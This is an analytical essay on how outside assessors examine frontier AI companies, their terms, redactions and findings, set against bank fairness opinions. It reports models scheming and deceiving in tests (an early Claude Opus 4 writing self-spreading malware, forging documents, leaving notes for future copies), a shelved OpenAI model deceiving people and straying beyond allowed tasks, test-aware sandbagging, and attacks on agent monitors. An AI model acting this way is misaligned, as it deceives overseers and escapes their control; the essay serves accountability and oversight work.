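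Suppose half of all developers are careful. Without any legal reward, 90 percent of the careful ones commission an assessment because they want the information, and 30 percent of the careless ones do so because a customer insists. A developer with an assessment then has a 75 percent chance of being careful. If a new law protects any developer that commissions an assessment, 98 percent of the careful developers and 90 percent of the careless ones might get one. The chance that a developer with an assessment is careful then falls to 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent for developers overall. The assessment was evidence of care only because careless developers had less reason to commission one. Fairness opinions seem to have lost their value as such evidence long ago, since nearly every target company gets one.

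A clean report doesn't help the court much either. Suppose 2 percent of careful developers' models and 18 percent of careless developers' models are unacceptable. Most careless developers have an acceptable model, so a strict assessor clears 84 percent of their models, compared with 96 percent for careful developers. If every developer gets an assessment, a clean report raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. To judge care, a court has to look at what the developer asked the assessor and what it did with the answer.

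*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a more general version of this argument. In its model, people differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve appearances. As the stakes rise, their behavior reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about how they would behave unjudged. Showing the behavior to additional observers can also make it less informative for the existing ones. If courts start rewarding clean assessments, customers who already relied on them may learn less from them. The fall in Delaware banks' valuations when lawsuits became more likely fits this pattern.

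Buying information is weak evidence that anyone intends to use it, even when the law doesn't reward the purchase. In 1981, the organizational researchers Martha Feldman and James March observed that organizations systematically gather more information than they use and still ask for more, partly because gathering it has symbolic value.

A good reply is that a legal reward might make careless companies safer, which matters more than helping courts identify them. If 500 of 1,000 developers are careless, the new law leads 300 of them to commission assessments they would otherwise have skipped. About 54 of their models are unacceptable, and strict assessors would catch 43 of those. If the developers fixed them, protecting the public from 43 dangerous models would far outweigh the loss of a signal for judges.

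Some evidence for the reply comes from Brazil, where similar students took the same standardized test either as a routine check on their schools or as an entrance exam for top universities. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found that the gap between rich and poor students widened when university places were at stake, which suggests that richer students were preparing for the test. But the scores also became better predictors of how students did at university, contrary to what one might expect from Frankel and Kartik's model.

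However, the Brazilian students could not choose their examiner or write their own questions. Careless developers who can choose, and who only need a report on file, will tend to hire lenient assessors, who would catch about 5 of the 54 unacceptable models. The other 49 would still reach the public, and the companies that released them would have legal protection. The reply also depends on developers fixing the problems they learn about, but Halden knew about six ways around its safeguards and released its model anyway. A legal reward is easiest to defend if someone other than the company chooses the assessor and the questions, and if the company has to act on the answers.

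### What to ask about a favorable report

A reader can test a company's care by asking what finding would have changed its decision. Halden could have written down before the assessment that it would delay the release if more than three of 100 attacks succeeded. Six successes would then have delayed the release. If no result would have delayed it, the assessment was not part of the decision, however good it was. A report that arrives after the release can be evidence about the model, but not about the care the company took in releasing it.

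It also helps to know who chose what to test. If the assessor chose, it probably left an area out because it thought the area less important or had no time for it, but if Halden chose, it may have left out an area where it expected trouble. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for what evaluation reports should contain, recommends stating who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, and what access and resources they had.

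Finding out **what the assessor was not shown** is harder, because an assessor can't list documents it has never heard of. The company has to state what it withheld, and someone has to be able to check that statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sampling the company's logs at random, comparing its public and private documents, and protecting employees who report omissions. It also proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, treating the refusal as a sign of bad news.

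Finally, a reader should ask **what happened to adverse findings**. The answer should cover every assessor the company engaged, including any whose work ended early. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders sometimes can't even learn who the assessors were. A company can have good reasons to hire more than one. Gelbach mentions a first expert who writes badly, and Halden might fix all six problems and pay for new tests. A clean report is new evidence if the model has really changed, but if Halden changed almost nothing before retesting, it only gave itself another chance at a clean report.

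A rule that forced companies to publish every bad result could lead some to stop testing. Sangiorgi and Spatt point to earlier theoretical work in which a seller who must disclose all results sometimes prefers not to find out. Such a rule therefore works better when a company can't avoid the assessment, or when customers treat the absence of a report as bad news.

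## On what terms do outside assessors examine AI companies?

Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) choose their own outside assessors and negotiate what those assessors may examine. They can also ask for confidential information to be left out of the published reports. A board has similar control over the bank that writes its fairness opinion. Pay works differently in that OpenAI says it never ties an assessor's pay to the result, and some assessors take no fee. Several assessors can also tell the public when a company has restricted their work.

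### What assessors examine

An assessor can test a model shortly before its release, as Halden's assessor did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside organizations tested how well early versions of GPT-5 could hack, plan laboratory work or deceive their overseers. Some received versions with fewer safeguards, so they could also measure the model's ability to do tasks it would normally refuse. Others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, and to judge how much it would help a novice.

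These tests measure a model's behavior, but an assessor can also review the company's reasoning about risk. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticize its methods. It changed the experiment in response and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

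METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its own models. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the company might already have crossed one of its early warning thresholds. The extra data matters because a reviewer who sees only the company's argument can find flaws in it but may miss dangers the company never mentioned.

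A third party can also check whether a company follows its safety framework, meaning its published rules for handling more dangerous models, by comparing what the company did with what it promised. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks the promises are not yet good enough for that. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather see outsiders investigate those questions and publish new evidence. Her point is sound because a company can comply fully with a promise that is too weak to protect anyone.

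Some of the risk comes from models that companies use internally but have not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR was looking for ways AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) might act against the companies using them.

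Companies have recently begun to place assessors inside their offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an embedded evaluator as someone with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Such a person could do any of the other kinds of assessment, and would also be present when something unexpected happened.

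*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The embedded assessments that OpenAI has arranged last weeks or months, so they are far from continuous, however much the assessors see.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, according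 to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other AI developers move faster.

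METR took no payment for this study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for model use, and METR used them mostly to analyze data. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

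Anthropic also dropped part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers know about the change only because METR published it. The check might have been impractical or embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of virology. It is in early discussions with several other organizations.

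Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks most like a board's relationship with its bank. Accenture will test Anthropic's newest models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Anthropic says this is because neither source exists yet.

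Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. If its evaluators found that Claude sometimes sabotages code, publishing the finding might annoy Anthropic, which pays Accenture, and would worry Accenture's clients, some of whom may be using Claude on Accenture's advice. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to fully meet that test.

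### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's older contracts restricted what outside assessors could disclose. In 2025 it published excerpts from its agreements with organizations that tested models before release. Assessors could use their work in research publications only if OpenAI first approved the text in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The agreements also treated the assessor's own results and the contract terms as confidential, so an assessor would have needed permission even to explain what it had agreed to.

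In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

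Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member, and it decides whether to grant any requests the team makes for more access during the pilot. The lab will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

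OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees the company. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. If it found that a released model was honest and an unreleased one deceived its users, the public would learn only about the honest one, while the committee would learn about both. The report could therefore still influence OpenAI's decisions, but for outsiders it would be seriously incomplete because it would leave out the models they know least about.

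Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. If they find no such behavior during internal use, that result will be the hardest to interpret, because Apollo can search only the records that OpenAI has kept and agreed to share.

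Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Suppose Halden adopted it, and one of its engineers told an assessor that the company had skipped a safety test before a release. The assessor could publish this only if Halden formally confirmed it or the assessor could establish it independently. If Halden refused to confirm it, the assessor could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an assessor may misunderstand them. But it gives the company a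 say over the information that documents are least likely to contain. Readers should treat a refusal as a bad sign, much as they would a bank's refusal to call a price fair.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It will look for bad behavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, and METR decides what to look for in it. This is a good division of the work, since a company that wanted an easy assessment would probably not have offered its largest run.

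By contrast, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will provide its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers to help them improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well be very useful to OpenAI, but an outsider has less reason to rely on its judgment of OpenAI's safety.

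The agreements disappointed people who had taken Altman's pledge literally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz was still pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors and given them valuable questions when nobody was forcing it to. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

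### How the terms compare with a bank's

| | Fairness opinion | Outside assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The board, often guided by managers | The AI company. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff |
| Who pays | The company that wants the opinion | Anthropic funds Accenture's work. METR (at Anthropic) and Transluce take no fee but receive free computing |
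| Does pay depend on the result? | Often, because most of the fee may depend on the deal closing | OpenAI says never. METR and Transluce have no fee at stake |
| Who sets the question | Custom does: is the price fair? The bank decides what "fair" means | Company and assessor agree on a scope. Anthropic dropped one check midway |
| Access | Forecasts from the company's managers, which the bank usually does not verify | Selected models and records for Transluce, employee-like access for METR at Anthropic |
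| Publication | Shareholders usually get the letter and a summary of the analysis before they vote | The assessor writes the report. The company can seek redactions, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
| Liability for error | The company usually agrees not to hold the bank liable for ordinary carelessness | Transluce's published terms do not mention it |
| Who can end it | The board can hire a different bank | The company can withdraw access, since it takes part voluntarily |

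The absence of a contingent fee is a real improvement, since METR loses no fee by criticizing Anthropic.

However, critics of fairness opinions worried even more about banks' hope of future business, and assessors have a similar problem because they need access to frontier models, which only a few companies can provide. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Losing Anthropic's cooperation could hurt METR more than losing one client would hurt a large bank, because a bank can find thousands of other companies to advise.

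Assessors seem more willing than banks to deliver bad news in public. Almost every fairness opinion that reaches shareholders calls the deal fair. By contrast, METR has published reports on new vulnerabilities that its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Part of the reason is that an assessor, unlike a bank, does not have to choose between approving a deal and ending it. It can report weaknesses, and the company can fix them and carry on. That makes criticism easier to publish, but a critical report may not stop the company from going ahead.

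An AI company may be given time to fix problems before an assessment is published, which has no real equivalent in a bank's work. If Halden's assessor published its six successful attacks immediately, criminals could copy them. A short delay therefore protects the public, but with a long one, customers could buy the model before learning about the attacks. The delay is easiest to justify when it has a fixed end and the assessor can describe the problem in general terms in the meantime.

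### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations published an open letter about embedded assessments. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks frontier developers to accept five conditions:

1. The evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, they have no other significant business with the company, and no payment depends on their findings.
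2. The company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. The evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company gets a time-limited chance to redact, and only to protect critical interests in areas such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
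4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and the evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
5. The evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

No arrangement with detailed public terms clearly meets all five conditions. Accenture's other business with Anthropic conflicts with the first. Transluce's pilot does not meet the fifth, and a blanket ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with the third.

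METR's study at Anthropic is a harder case because Anthropic could argue that information that would speed up its competitors is critical intellectual property, and even that keeping it secret makes the world safer by slowing the race. The signatories accept that companies may protect critical interests but do not explain who decides what is critical. If the company decides, it can satisfy the condition while removing most of the evidence. The condition would be much stronger if a neutral person could read the disputed passages and overrule the company.

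Some of the signatories work for assessors, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. These signatories benefit professionally from better access, and a rule against other commercial business would exclude some competitors. Still, the conditions are mostly what an outsider would want, and the signatories also include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

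The signatories point to the AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that companies and assessors could adopt more widely, and cite early use of it by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI in its final report. If every assessor did this, readers could compare assessments much more easily, for example by checking how long each team had and whether the company had approved the assessor's staff. Such a standard helps readers even when the terms are bad, as long as the assessor is free to disclose them.

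### The dispute over METR's independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) calls the comparison baseless in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

The argument about closeness starts with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candor but thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges thinks could be worth many millions of dollars. METR also recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The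 program was funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Some of these links are more worrying than others. If METR had to buy its tokens, it would be paying Anthropic for the chance to examine the company, which seems unlikely to make METR more independent. Free tokens that METR uses only for an assessment are like the desk and documents that a company gives its auditor, but they are closer to a fee if METR also uses them for research it would otherwise have to pay for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected its money to reach METR through RAND, but admits having no proof. METR also has other support, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six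 months.

The social ties are harder to dismiss, because people find it unpleasant to accuse their friends of recklessness and may give them the benefit of the doubt without noticing. METR's disclosures let readers take this bias into account but don't remove it. But few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and many of them have worked or studied together. A strict ban on social ties might leave assessors who are independent but can't tell when a company is fooling them.

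Gyges is right about the numbers. METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. That can be enough to answer one well-chosen question, but it is far too little to monitor everything a company of that size does.

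Anthropic can remove METR as an assessor whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR's right to publish gives it some protection, because Anthropic would look bad if it expelled an assessor after a critical report. But this protection is much weaker than legal authority, and it works only if outsiders can tell whether the criticism was justified.

In an essay published nine days after Gyges's, Cotra argues that if assessors publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can form their own views and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Readers could then judge an assessor without first resolving disputes about its personal ties. She accepts that redactions will sometimes limit what readers can check. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, redactions hid most of the best evidence, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment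 when its independence was already in dispute.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic on November 27, 2026 about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on December 4, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to supply the unredacted report, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The company accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason to keep information from the public is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it had already trusted METR's staff with the same information.

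## What have outside AI assessments found, and what did companies do about it?

Outside assessors have mostly agreed with AI companies that the risk of catastrophe from current models is low. They have also published long lists of objections to their clients' reasoning, unlike the banks that write fairness opinions. Companies have responded by rewriting reports, changing experiments and patching monitoring systems. There seems to be no public case in which an outside assessor's finding stopped a company from releasing a finished model.

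### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or hiding flaws in code. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report arguing that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It gave METR the full text, a critique by its own staff and sample data from earlier tests, and METR also interviewed employees.

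METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without writing out any reasoning that would reveal them. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original issues had been removed. METR says that Anthropic's published report addressed many of them. A company that wants the information from an assessment should revise its report in response to criticism. In RBC's opinion on Rural/Metro, by contrast, the bank's figures shifted in favor of its client's deal. But METR's final review also looks milder than its first impression, and readers know this only because METR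 published the earlier count.

Anthropic gave METR similar access for its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that are missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. METR had two major objections: Opus 4.6 might recognize tests and behave well only during them, and Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not yet do long, complicated work alone was a small survey of its own employees. METR also marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's checks.

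Some of the private answers raised new doubts. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was worryingly good at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. The company told METR privately that the experiment behind this finding had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public report to match a revised draft it had seen on March 3.

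The harshest review came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but METR (2026) thought the evidence didn't support this. Anthropic had surveyed employees about how they used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote a second review that allowed for the expected changes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found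 the conclusion inadequately supported.

If METR had written its reviews like a bank's fairness opinions, each would have consisted of the same sentence, that the risk is low. A customer could not have learned that METR found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate.

### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for the speed of the company's AI progress, because models that help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check them. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

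To double the pace of progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally accounts for half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, better methods must arrive three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if only their own work gets faster, discoveries speed up by less than that work does. Cotra estimates, very roughly, that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster to double the company's rate of progress.

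In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

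The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic's estimate leaned low. But it omitted what readers most needed to know, that the company might already have passed the threshold. A bank does something similar when it calls a price fair without mentioning that the price is near the bottom of its range.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part about misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more data for the part about automated research. It found that the risk of catastrophe was low, but that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. This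 finding applied to the models Anthropic had on July 15, and METR published it nearly four months later, on November 5.

### The study with most of its evidence removed

On the same day, METR published its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic had let METR interview researchers and had shown it test scores for unreleased models, internal data about training, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

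Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup at the time of the study.

Readers can check only part of this. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. A true figure of 1.1 would mean the pace had hardly changed, while 2.9 would put Anthropic far past its threshold.

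Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers who trust METR should believe the figure is probably near two, while others have only the range from 1.1 to 2.9 to go on.

Anthropic did not dispute the result. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the full version.

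In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's two reports, it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

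The policy allows this reason because the threshold applies to expected as well as observed progress. By giving it, Anthropic could also accept that it had met the threshold in November without agreeing that it might have met it in July. It is hard to tell how much METR influenced the decision. Anthropic was already warning investors before METR published, but by then it had probably read METR's draft, since it had decided what to remove.

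METR's disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against the charge that METR is a rubber stamp, but weaker evidence than it first seems. A company about to sell shares may not mind an outside expert reporting that its products are improving twice as fast as before. A finding that Claude often deceives customers would have better tested METR's independence and Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish.

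### The silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have made themselves very hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

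METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use in the public report. They had no right to approve the public text, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. This was an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

However, until a company approved the use of its information, it could read METR's private findings about its own systems and then leave the project without METR telling anyone. If six companies had started and the two with the most worrying results had left, readers would have seen only a report about the other four. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under METR's terms, readers would not have known if it had.

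The companies could also remove or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes in the report only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that this judgment was subjective and that the report had lost some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR said it accepted such terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It wrote that this had influenced the project's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

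Leaving out poorly supported claims is normal scientific practice, but it creates a bias if unflattering claims have to meet a higher standard than flattering ones. Outsiders cannot check whether that happened. The missing comparisons are a more obvious loss, because a customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would want to know which one monitors its agents more carefully. METR stands by its conclusions. Its admission is more candid than anything in a typical fairness opinion, and readers can infer from it the direction in which the report is likely to be wrong, though not by how much.

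METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems by attacking them. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises. One METR employee worked at Anthropic, and another worked at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

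If the patches work, this is one of the clearest cases of an outside assessment making a company safer. A flaw in a monitoring system is easy to demonstrate, and the company can fix it without agreeing with anyone about how dangerous its models are.

### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic, because the model schemed and deceived so often. In Apollo's artificial scenarios, the model tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

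Anthropic published the advice in May 2025 in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The company explained that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had largely fixed this before release. Anthropic therefore did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but it would probably have kept training that version regardless of the advice. Apollo's published advice did not cover the finished model, so readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests. METR later asked for non-public details of how Anthropic had dealt with a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions, which may have been the same problem, before it agreed in October that the risk was low.

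A government body has more freedom to publish bad news because it does not depend on AI companies for its income. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on how well two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could hack into its hardest simulated company network. Both succeeded without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

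This alarming result was consistent with the "Critical" rating OpenAI had already given both models for hacking ability. The institute published it about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for publication to stop the release. The institute may have told OpenAI earlier, in which case the finding could have influenced the safeguards without the public knowing.

Companies can also deny access to a public body that does not depend on them for money. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing in September 2026. In December, a British minister told Parliament that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The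 minister's answer does not mention the refusal.

At least one company has held back a model because of its own tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

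Companies usually test their models before outside assessors do, so the assessors mostly see models that have already passed. Even a strict outside assessor may therefore find few unacceptable models, and a lack of such findings doesn't show that only inside tests matter. Suppose companies finish 20 models, two of them unacceptable, and their own tests catch 80 percent of the unacceptable ones. On average, 0.4 unacceptable models remain. A strict outside assessor who also catches 80 percent, and whose mistakes are independent of the companies', would find 0.32 of them, or about one for every 60 models finished. If the companies' own tests caught only 20 percent, the same assessor would find about one for every 16.

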